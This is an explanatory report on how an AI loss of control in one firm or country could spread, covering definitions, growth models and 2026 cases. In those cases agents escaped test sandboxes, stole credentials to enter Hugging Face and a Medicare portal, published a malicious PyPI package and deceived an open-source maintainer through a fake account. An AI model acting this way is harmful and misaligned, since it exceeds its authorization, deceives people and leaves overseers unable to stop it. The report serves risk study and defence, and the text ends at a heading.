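# How a Localized AI Loss of Control Could Spread Beyond Its Origin

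## What a localized loss of control is and how one could spread

A loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorized and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. It is localized if it starts inside one firm, sector or country. Concern centres on agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account so that they can take a series of actions by themselves. Firms that use agents share networks, software suppliers, cloud providers, banks and often the same underlying model. Each of these links is a possible channel through which the AI system, its behaviour or the damage it does can reach others.

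People who want to stop a spread close the channels it uses by revoking an agent's access, withdrawing a model, blocking traffic or freezing payments. Any deliberate step of this kind is a cut. The record of AI systems acting without authorization is still short, so most of the evidence on how spread works, and on how well cuts work, comes from ordinary outages, cyberattacks and sanctions. No AI acted on its own in those cases, so they are only analogies.

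### Two scales for loss of control

Researchers and lawmakers have not settled on one definition of loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this could already include a model that cheats on a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a much stricter definition. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts its wording in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Hardly anything to date would meet this stricter definition.

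Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tried to find out what writers on the subject actually have in mind. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then placed the 12 on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and drew three degrees from the result:

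- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The threshold between Deviation and the more severe categories is about $1.4 billion. This is the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the Bounded range, four into the Strict range and none into Deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that Deviation is not loss of control. They classify as Deviation a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked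 it only to find the cheapest option.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event as low in severity but high in persistence. This is a weakness for studying spread, because an event that costs little in its first week but resists every attempt to stop it is the kind that spreads. Based on an early cost estimate, that event would be classified as a Deviation.

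*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, defines loss of control as a still hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorized constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. Its approach comes from military intelligence, where analysts list the signs of an attack in advance and then watch for them. The paper lists seven signs of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, the pursuit of goals that only looked right in training, and gradual drift. Its scale has five severity levels above a baseline of zero.

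| IST level | What marks it |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Signs in research or controlled evaluations only |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different deployments; two or more signs in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more signs in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
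| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms, including containment, fail and harm occurs at scale; effects may cascade across interconnected systems or critical infrastructure |

Apollo's degrees grade an outcome by the harm it causes, while IST's levels grade the evidence, meaning where the behaviour appeared, how often and in what combination. Measurable harm becomes a factor only at Level 4, so a case can reach Level 3 without doing much harm. IST's top level, Level 5, still allows for "limited containment options", while Apollo's Strict loss of control allows for none. The IST scale also accounts for spread, since moving from Level 2 to Level 3 largely means going from one deployment to several.

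The scales can rate the same incident very differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into the AI company Hugging Face at Level 2, together with incidents at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute. On Apollo's scale, all of these would be Deviations unless their costs passed $1.4 billion. IST's rating is also debatable, because one agent in the UK tests showed unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together, and the February table lists three signs in a single case under Level 4.

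Apollo's threshold is too high for studying spread, because a problem that has already cost $1.4 billion has probably left the place where it began, and it is more useful to contain it earlier. The broader test is whether the system is acting outside its authorization and whether its operators can promptly stop it. This test catches cases while they are small, but it also catches many that would never have spread.

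### One firm, one sector, one country

"Localized" describes only how a problem starts, and the problem may still spread. Stix and colleagues note that events in one country or a few could set off even a Strict loss of control. What the word means in practice depends on the size of the place, which an invented example for each size can illustrate.

A loss of control can be confined to one firm. For example, a freight company might use an agent to book lorries, where every system the agent touches belongs to the company. The agent runs into a spending limit and creates extra accounts to get round it. Staff revoke its access key, but the bookings continue through the other accounts.

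A loss of control can be confined to one sector. In one hypothetical case, nine electricity operators license the same switching assistant from one vendor. After an update, the assistant keeps overloaded lines in service and reissues the command each time a dispatcher cancels it. Hospitals and banks do not use the product. All nine operators have the problem on the same night, even though they have no significant contact with one another.

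Suppose a government runs a national identity and payments service, and ministries, banks and telephone companies have built agents on it. The agents begin to approve one another's access requests, and officials cannot switch them off without halting wages and pensions. The loss of control is at first confined to the country because no foreign organization is connected to the service.

The three sizes do not always fit inside one another. A single firm may have customers in 60 countries, so a loss of control inside it is local in law but global in geography. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the first example, an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt a production environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. The agent's actions stayed within one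 company, but an outage also affects anyone who relies on the service. Bollinger and colleagues nonetheless wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world loss of control, so whether an incident like this counts depends heavily on the definition.

### What can travel

The AI system itself can spread in two ways. Someone, or the system, can copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine, where anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The system can also stay on its original servers and act elsewhere through stolen passwords or open network connections. Shutting down the original servers ends this remote access but does not stop a copy on another machine.

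A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, wanted or unwanted, and it can spread without any agent escaping. It can pass into other models when developers continue training from the first model's weights or train on its outputs, even if the original has been offline for months. Something similar can happen without training. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pick up an unsafe plan from a message or shared file and carry it on, while their weights stay the same. Resetting the session clears the plan from that session, but not from the shared file.

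Effects are the outages, financial losses and panic that follow a localized loss of control. They can reach organizations that use no AI. A bank that loses a payment provider suffers in the same way whether an AI agent or a flood took the provider down, and its depositors may still be queuing to withdraw their money long after engineers have switched the agent off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a conceptual reason to treat effects separately, arguing that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining control.

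Gruetzemacher draws a related distinction between accidental and adversarial loss of control. Accidental cases come from systems that interact too fast or are too tightly coupled for people to oversee, and they stop once someone breaks the coupling. An adversarial system adapts to the response. It might leave dormant clones on other devices and restart when the restrictions lift, so responders would still have to find and remove it after cutting its connections.

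### Contagion and common-mode failure

Contagion is the spread of a failure from one party to the next along a link between them. A common-mode failure occurs when many parties fail at once because they depend on the same component. Both can cause failures in many places, so they look alike at a glance.

Suppose that hospital A's scheduling agent sends corrupted records to hospital B, whose own agent accepts them and passes them to hospital C. This is contagion, and B can protect itself and C by blocking A's messages in time. If all three hospitals instead run the same model and receive the same faulty update at midnight, the result is a common-mode failure. Blocking messages between the hospitals would not help, because the fault did not spread through them. Containing it requires withdrawing the model or restoring the earlier version. Timing can help distinguish the two. Contagion affects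 systems one after another, along links that an investigator can trace, whereas common-mode failure affects them at nearly the same time and in no particular order.

In *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define cross-system cascade risk as the possibility that a local AI-mediated failure propagates beyond its origin through technical, organizational or supply-chain dependencies. They also warn that a compromise in any of the data, weights, libraries or cloud services behind an AI system can create common-mode risk across otherwise unrelated organizations. A single incident can involve both risks. In their electricity-grid scenario, an attacker corrupts a source that an operator's AI assistant consults, and the operator accepts a plausible but unsafe switching recommendation. The action puts stress on neighbouring systems, while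 other tools keep reusing the false information.

Counting suppliers is a poor way to check for common-mode risk. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates this problem with three AI reviewers, two of which must approve an action. When the evidence all three shared was faulty, the group approved unsafe actions in 97.3% of runs. Changing only the model labels reduced this to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate paths to their evidence reduced it to 6.7%. The simulation has the fault built in, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how often it occurs.

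Contagion can also be easier among agents built on the same model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that these agents tend to share blind spots, so the agent that receives an error is less likely to notice it.

### When a spread grows

Contagion grows when each case produces, on average, more than one further case, and dies out when each produces less than one. Wu and colleagues write this average as *R₀ = d × q*, where *d* is the number of others that an affected agent reaches before somebody or something stops it, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour.

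Because *d* depends on how long a case stays active, the speed of response directly affects whether the behaviour keeps spreading. Suppose each affected agent contacts two others an hour, and each contact has a 20% chance of adopting its behaviour. If each agent runs for five hours, it makes ten contacts and produces two new cases on average, so the spread grows. If operators stop each agent after two hours, it makes four contacts and produces an average of 0.8 new cases. The spread then ends after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first, even though operators haven't blocked every message.

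A product above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain, because the first case may infect no other agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the size of an outbreak that takes off in a large, randomly connected fleet of agents. The affected share *S* solves *S = 1 − e^(−βS)*, where *β* is the same product of links and transmission chance. At *β* = 2, about 80% of the fleet is affected. If the owner splits the fleet into eight isolated segments, an outbreak from a single case stays within one segment and affects at most about 10% of the fleet. Segmentation does not contain a common-mode failure, which starts in all eight segments at once.

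Real values of *q* are hard to obtain. Wu and colleagues ran four model set-ups through 20 scenarios and recorded prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks. When they inserted unsafe, half-finished work into the agent's history and told it to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. The unsafe histories were synthetic, and the experiment did not test whether an affected agent would pass anything on, so it did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine *R₀* from such a benchmark.

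They also list factors that shift the threshold: finite capacity, repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and rules that block an action. For example, an agent that messages the same two colleagues ten times has two links, and counting ten would greatly overstate the danger. A simple average also misleads when some parties have far more links than others, because a few highly connected parties can sustain a spread that the typical one could not.

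### How much delay a cut gives

Few cuts are complete. Leakage, written *L*, is the share of the original flow that continues afterwards, so an 80% cut has a leakage of 0.2. If the problem at the source doubles every *T*, then at time *t* it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t/T*), and what reaches other places grows in proportion. The cut multiplies this outflow by *L*. Multiplying an exponential curve by a constant has the same effect as sliding it to the right, and the distance it slides is

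delay ≈ *T* × log₂(1/*L*).

An 80% cut therefore gains 2.3 doublings and a 99% cut gains 6.6.

| Share of flow cut | Doublings gained | Delay if the problem doubles every 6 hours | Delay if it doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 6 hours | 7 days |
| 80% | 2.3 | 14 hours | 16 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | 20 hours | 23 days |
| 99% | 6.6 | 40 hours | 47 days |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 60 hours | 70 days |

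Each halving of the leakage adds only one doubling time, so the last few percentage points of a cut add far more time than the first fifty. The time gained also depends on how fast the problem spreads. In the table, the same cut gives a government more than two weeks against a slow spread but less than a day against a fast one.

The formula assumes that growth at the source continues and that spread elsewhere is proportional to the flow. If growth at the source stops, the formula underestimates the benefit of cutting the flow, because the cut may then prevent spread altogether instead of delaying it. Suppose the source would have sent out ten transmissions before its operators fixed it. An 80% cut leaves two on average, and a Poisson estimate gives a 14% chance that none gets through. A 99% cut raises that chance to 90%.

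A cut can also reduce spread less than proportionally. This happens when one crossing is enough: if somebody has already copied a file of model weights abroad, blocking 99% of later traffic will not bring it back. It also happens when an adversarial system moves its activity to the links that remain open, so that leakage rises after the cut. If the problem is already growing by itself on the far side, a cut stops only new arrivals, and the gain shrinks towards zero. The formula does not apply to a common-mode failure unless the cut falls on the shared component.

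### Three questions for every channel

A channel's reach is the number of parties it connects to and the kinds of thing that can pass through it, whether the system, its dispositions or its effects. A password may open one company's servers, while a popular foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which many products run) underlies thousands of services. The number of parties reached is the number of links in the growth condition and, for a shared component, the number that can fail together.

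A link's time to cut runs from the start of the problem to the moment the link stops carrying it. This includes the time people take to notice the problem, which can be longer than the time they take to cut the link. A problem that doubles every six hours grows 256-fold in two days, and an 80% cut made at that point delays it by about 14 hours.

When damage grows with volume, as with lost payments or bad data, the right measure of leakage is the share of the flow that still gets through. When a problem needs to cross only once, the right measure is the chance that at least one copy gets through, because that can happen even when nearly all traffic is blocked.

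## Network access and exposed credentials

An agent that crosses from one organization into another uses the connections that people and ordinary software already use. Sometimes a permitted connection leads further than its owner intended, as when a firm lets agents fetch software through an internal server that can reach the internet. Sometimes the agent holds a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves a user's identity to a service. People leave credentials in public files by mistake, and many services accept them from anyone. An agent that takes over a machine trusted by a company's private network can also reach systems that refuse outsiders.

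In every case in this section, an AI system accessed outside computers without authorization, so these are direct examples rather than analogies. But they all happened while AI developers or their contractors were testing models or running them internally, which limits what the cases show about agents in ordinary commercial use.

### From OpenAI's test environment to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. These systems serve Hugging Face's users. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from the rest of a network. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally keep its models from risky cyber activity to measure their full ability. Some of the agents ran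 on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the intrusion was the work of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Link | What opened it | First recorded use (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment to the open internet | A proxy server meant only to supply software packages | 8 July, 00:06 |
| Internet to a sandbox hosted on Modal, a cloud company | A Modal customer's application that asked for no login | 9 July, 08:30 |
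| Outside sandbox to Hugging Face's production servers | Exposed user credentials and a service that processes uploaded datasets | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Production servers to connected clusters | Credentials stored on the servers | 12 July, around midnight |
| Outside sandbox to private source code | A key to Hugging Face's private network | 12 July, 22:59 |

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but OpenAI let agents install software through a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from outside on their behalf. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that let them reach other websites. They all shared this proxy and also used it to leave notes for one another.

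For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organization Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. About 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack. Agents could use the board to share what they found with all the others. On 10 July, for instance, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them there.

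Of the board's users, 58% joined the attack, a rare field observation of agents adopting an unsafe plan from one another. This percentage is not the *q* of the growth condition, the chance of adoption per contact, because an agent could read many messages before it joined. Many of the agents were also already looking for a way to cheat when they arrived, usually because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. The counts are approximate because the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

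The second link depended on a mistake by a Modal customer. According to a statement by Modal's chief technology officer, reproduced in Willison (2026), the customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and Modal's own platform was not breached. The agents used this customer's sandbox as a base for the rest of the campaign. They also stored files and credentials in someone's account at another outside service, which OpenAI does not name.

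Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, and the agents obtained credentials for the production system through this service. They were running commands on one server by 16:07 on 11 July and eventually ran them on 41. Within 13 hours of the first command, they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers that a company manages together. The credentials they collected there gave access to databases, the staff messaging platform, the source code store and the company's private network. Dozens more were for other firms' services.

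Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's account as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them on 11 July, a Saturday. Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026). A high failure rate does little to prevent spread through this channel, because the agents needed only one success at each step and lost almost nothing when an attempt failed.

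Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark. The company found no tampering with public models or packages. The agents proposed a change to its source code, but the change was never included in a release. The intrusion therefore passed through several organizations, but none became a new source of spread, and the agents kept running on OpenAI's servers throughout.

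### Who cut the links, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when an automated system that looks for patterns in security signals flagged it. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". The last recovered action dates from the afternoon of Monday 13 July, so access was probably cut off that day, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained credentials from the servers. Part of the decline in activity may have had another cause, because METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July and could not establish why.

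OpenAI was much slower, although its staff had several warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents used the proxy so heavily that it went down. OpenAI then took the compromised proxy offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By six minutes past midnight, the agents were back on the internet through a different route.

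On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. An alert at 12:03 on 19 July about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems eventually led to the discovery. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at the unnamed outside service, contacted Hugging Face and matched the evidence. OpenAI made this public the next day.

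OpenAI acted about five and a half hours after the alert, but almost 12 days after the agents regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face had closed its own side. Nearly all of those 12 days passed before OpenAI noticed the access. One could argue that operators who can stop a system in an afternoon have not lost control of it, but these operators could not promptly stop something they had not noticed.

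The two cuts also differed in scope. Hugging Face could close only its own systems, and it did so without knowing whose agents it was shutting out. Only OpenAI could stop the agents everywhere. If they had turned to another company between 13 and 19 July, Hugging Face's actions would not have protected it.

### The Medicare portal and the Irregular tests

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of its older agent runs and found an earlier case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a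 public portal for national health insurance figures, and read non-public files there. OpenAI and the government found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

Google's and Meta's cases both arose in tests by Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates models for several AI developers. According to Google's account in Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, the model was told to obtain information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one, and a configuration error left the internet accessible to it. Less detail is available about Meta's case. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said that its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced cyberattack.

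| Case (2026) | Link used | Who noticed | Time to cut | Did the agent stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | A flaw in a public website, with no login | OpenAI, in a review in August | 87 days until repairs were under way | No, it worked around the portal's blocks |
| Google's Gemini, May | Unintended internet access, then a guessed password at one company and logins found online for two others | Irregular, which told Google in late July | The agent ended each intrusion; Google learned of them two to three months later | Yes, according to Google |
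| Meta's model, July | Unintended internet access in Irregular's tests | Irregular, which told the affected developers in late July | Unclear; Irregular had fixed the fault by mid-September | Unclear |

OpenAI had a record of the Medicare incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, four days after reading it. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept any access, so for most of this period the danger was that somebody else would find the same flaw.

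Irregular told reporters that Google's case had the same cause as the cases already public. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* identifies those as Meta's and Anthropic's. Models from three competing developers therefore got into outside systems through one contractor's faulty setup. This was a common-mode failure, so a repair at Irregular could close the route for all three. OpenAI's intrusion, which some press reports count among the Irregular cases, happened in a July evaluation that ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

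Google says that Gemini stopped in all three instances when it recognized that the systems were real, while Anthropic's Claude did not, according to ETV Bharat. A model's restraint may limit how far an intrusion goes even when the isolation around it fails. However, the evidence for Gemini's restraint is Google's own account, and Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing until *The Wall Street Journal* reported them in September.

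### Whether the tests exaggerate the danger

People who study these cases disagree about how much they prove. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the July attack "a major warning shot". On this reading, spread between firms has now been observed. The best support for this reading is that everything beyond OpenAI's proxy was part of the ordinary internet. Nobody built the open sandbox at Modal, the credentials in public datasets or the flaws at Hugging Face for a test, and other agents can find similar weaknesses elsewhere.

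The opposing view is that the cases are artefacts of testing with lowered safeguards and weak isolation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* quotes OpenAI as reporting that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also applied its automatic review system to some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks an openly available model from 2025 with the right tools could have escaped in the same way. He thinks the event surprises people only because they assume OpenAI's sandboxes are sounder than they are.

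OpenAI reported the 100-fold reduction itself, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. If the figure is right, it matters most for how agents recruit one another. Suppose each agent that joins an attack draws in 20 more on average. If agents become 100 times less likely to join, that number falls to 0.2 and recruitment dies out. The reduction helps less against the first break-in, because companies may run far more agents in their products than OpenAI ran in this test. With 100 times as many agents, each 100 times less likely to break in somewhere, the expected number of break-ins is the same as before.

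Ptacek's argument also gives reason for concern. If an older model that anyone can download is capable enough, the conditions at OpenAI could arise elsewhere, because anyone running such a model can leave its safeguards off and other organizations also have weak sandboxes.

The Medicare case is the hardest to explain as an artefact. The agent ran without the usual safeguards, but its task was to look up health spending, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Something similar had happened in May, when an OpenAI agent in a training run could not find a protein database file and used somebody's exposed credential to search for it on Hugging Face. In both cases, the agent met an obstacle during an ordinary task and looked for a way around it.

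On balance, the cases show that agents can get from one firm's systems into another's and will do so without instructions. They don't provide a usable estimate of how often this happens with commercial products. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and only a handful of intrusions have become public, so the chance per run looks tiny. That doesn't offer much reassurance when a developer runs billions of them, and the review may have missed some intrusions.

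### What revoking credentials stops, and what it leaves

Revoking a credential makes a service refuse it from then on. This is usually the fastest way for an organization under attack to cut off access, and it requires no knowledge of the intruder. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken, and began replacing others as a precaution. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials a week later, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

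Revoking credentials does not recover data that has already been copied. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private dataset file, and had put some private material into public repositories. Hugging Face could delete the material on its own site, but it had no control over the copies inside OpenAI's environment, and for a week it did not know they were there.

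Changing passwords also leaves in place any access that the intruder has set up for itself. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up the proxy on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, which would have kept working after the original passwords were changed. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers from scratch. This is safer than searching them for hidden programs because it also removes the ones nobody has found, but it helps only on machines that the defenders know about.

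Stolen signing keys are a worse problem because a service uses its signing key to issue credentials, so whoever has the key can make new ones as fast as defenders revoke the old. On 19 July a different internal OpenAI model, in a separate test, came across key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy's storage and used it to issue itself a new administrator credential. Defenders can stop this by replacing the signing key, but that also invalidates every legitimate user's credentials, and a company may hesitate to do that over a weekend in response to an unclear alert.

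Some credentials are also beyond the victim's direct control. The dozens of third-party keys that the agents collected at Hugging Face gave access to other companies' services, so revoking them meant going through each service. The 14 tokens from the public dataset belonged to individual users, and Hugging Face advised its whole community to replace their access tokens. In the Medicare case, the agent had entered without an account, so there was no credential to revoke, and only repairing the portal could cut off access.

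## Software packages and automatic updates

Organizations fetch code from their suppliers and run it on their own systems, often without inspecting it. If an AI system changes that code at the source, the change can spread to many organizations at once, including ones the system has never contacted. Stolen credentials, by comparison, usually get an intruder into one organization at a time.

AI systems have tried this in the real world at least twice. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test, and an agent running on the same model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often models attempt such attacks, but only in simulations. The other cases in this section are analogies, in which people wrote the malicious code or made the mistake.

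### Packages, updates and scripts

Most programs contain components that other people wrote. Developers publish these components as packages in public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anyone can install them with a single command. Packages often depend on other packages, which the installer also fetches, so a firm may run code from hundreds of authors it never chose. Many projects also accept new versions automatically, so if an attacker publishes a malicious one, some projects will build it into their own software within hours.

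With automatic updates, the vendor decides when new code arrives, and every customer may get it within minutes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers. This was a common-mode failure rather than contagion, because the computers all received the same file from CrowdStrike and did not pass the fault to one another. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and other large organizations.

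Websites also load scripts from suppliers, for example to measure traffic or show adverts. Each visitor's browser fetches the script from the supplier's server, so changes to it take effect without any action by the website's owner. In June 2024 the security firm Sansec reported that Polyfill, a script service used by more than 100,000 websites, had begun sending malicious code to some visitors after a new owner took over its domain. Website owners can tell browsers to reject any copy that differs from an approved one, but this also blocks the supplier's legitimate changes.

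### How a package spreads by itself

A malicious package usually affects only the machines that install it. It can become a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, if one of those machines belongs to a developer who publishes packages. A registry accepts new releases from anyone who presents the developer's publishing credential. Malicious code that finds this credential can add itself to the developer's own packages and publish them as new versions. Other people install these because they trust the developer, and some of them publish packages that the code can infect in the same way.

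Whether the worm keeps growing depends on how quickly registries remove the bad releases. Suppose 400 machines an hour install each bad release, and one in 200 holds a credential that leads to another bad release. Each release produces two more per hour. A release removed after three hours produces six others on average, and the worm grows quickly, while one removed after 20 minutes produces 0.67, and the worm dies out. The stolen credential also has to be revoked, or the worm can publish again.

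Two waves of such malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, struck in May and June 2026. SC Media (2026) summarizes their reach, drawing on a review by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, a security community. The first wave compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads. That total reflects how widely people used the packages, and far fewer machines may have run a malicious version. The malware also infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material, and OpenAI then replaced its certificates. The second wave planted backdoors in 32 Red Hat packages for cloud services and led GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

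The malware also exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. These files can contain instructions or commands that an assistant follows whenever somebody opens the project, so the malicious code may still be able to run after the package is deleted.

### Claude Mythos 5's package on PyPI

Anthropic was testing Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. The challenge ran in an environment from Irregular, the contractor whose faulty setup also let Google's and Meta's models reach outside systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did.

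Mythos 5 found that the fictional company's files instructed new staff to install a PyPI package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name, expecting the company's computers to install it. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a number, but all of them failed. It eventually found a free email provider that let it register.

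The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner at a security company that Mythos 5 had no information about when it published the package. The company routinely installs PyPI packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise. Anthropic regards the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure,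 but says the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

PyPI's own security systems automatically removed the package after an hour, but the security company did not notice that it had lost credentials. Anthropic found the incident in late July while reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and began notifying the affected organizations on 27 July. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), Anthropic has not said when the incident took place, so outsiders cannot work out how long the stolen credentials kept working.

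### The agent that argued with a student

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the most the models could do. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

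That agent had found a domain name in the test network's records and later saw the same domain in a real developer's email address. According to SC Media (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's open-source project, myNetwork, would give it control of a target in the exercise. It proposed a change to the project's code that contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malware.

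Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent altered the code to hide what it had done, argued with Demir in the public discussion and kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change. It then joined the discussion from a second fake account, claiming to be a user who had checked the code independently. Demir later told Reuters that the replies had made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

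The agent also emailed malicious files to two developers and hid instructions for another project's AI coding assistant in a report on that project. Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. OpenAI's agents had cooperated through an improvised message board in the same month, so models from two AI developers have now picked up plans from messages left by other agents.

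The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, nearly all the time that could have been saved passed before anyone noticed the activity. UK AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

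### How often models attempt it

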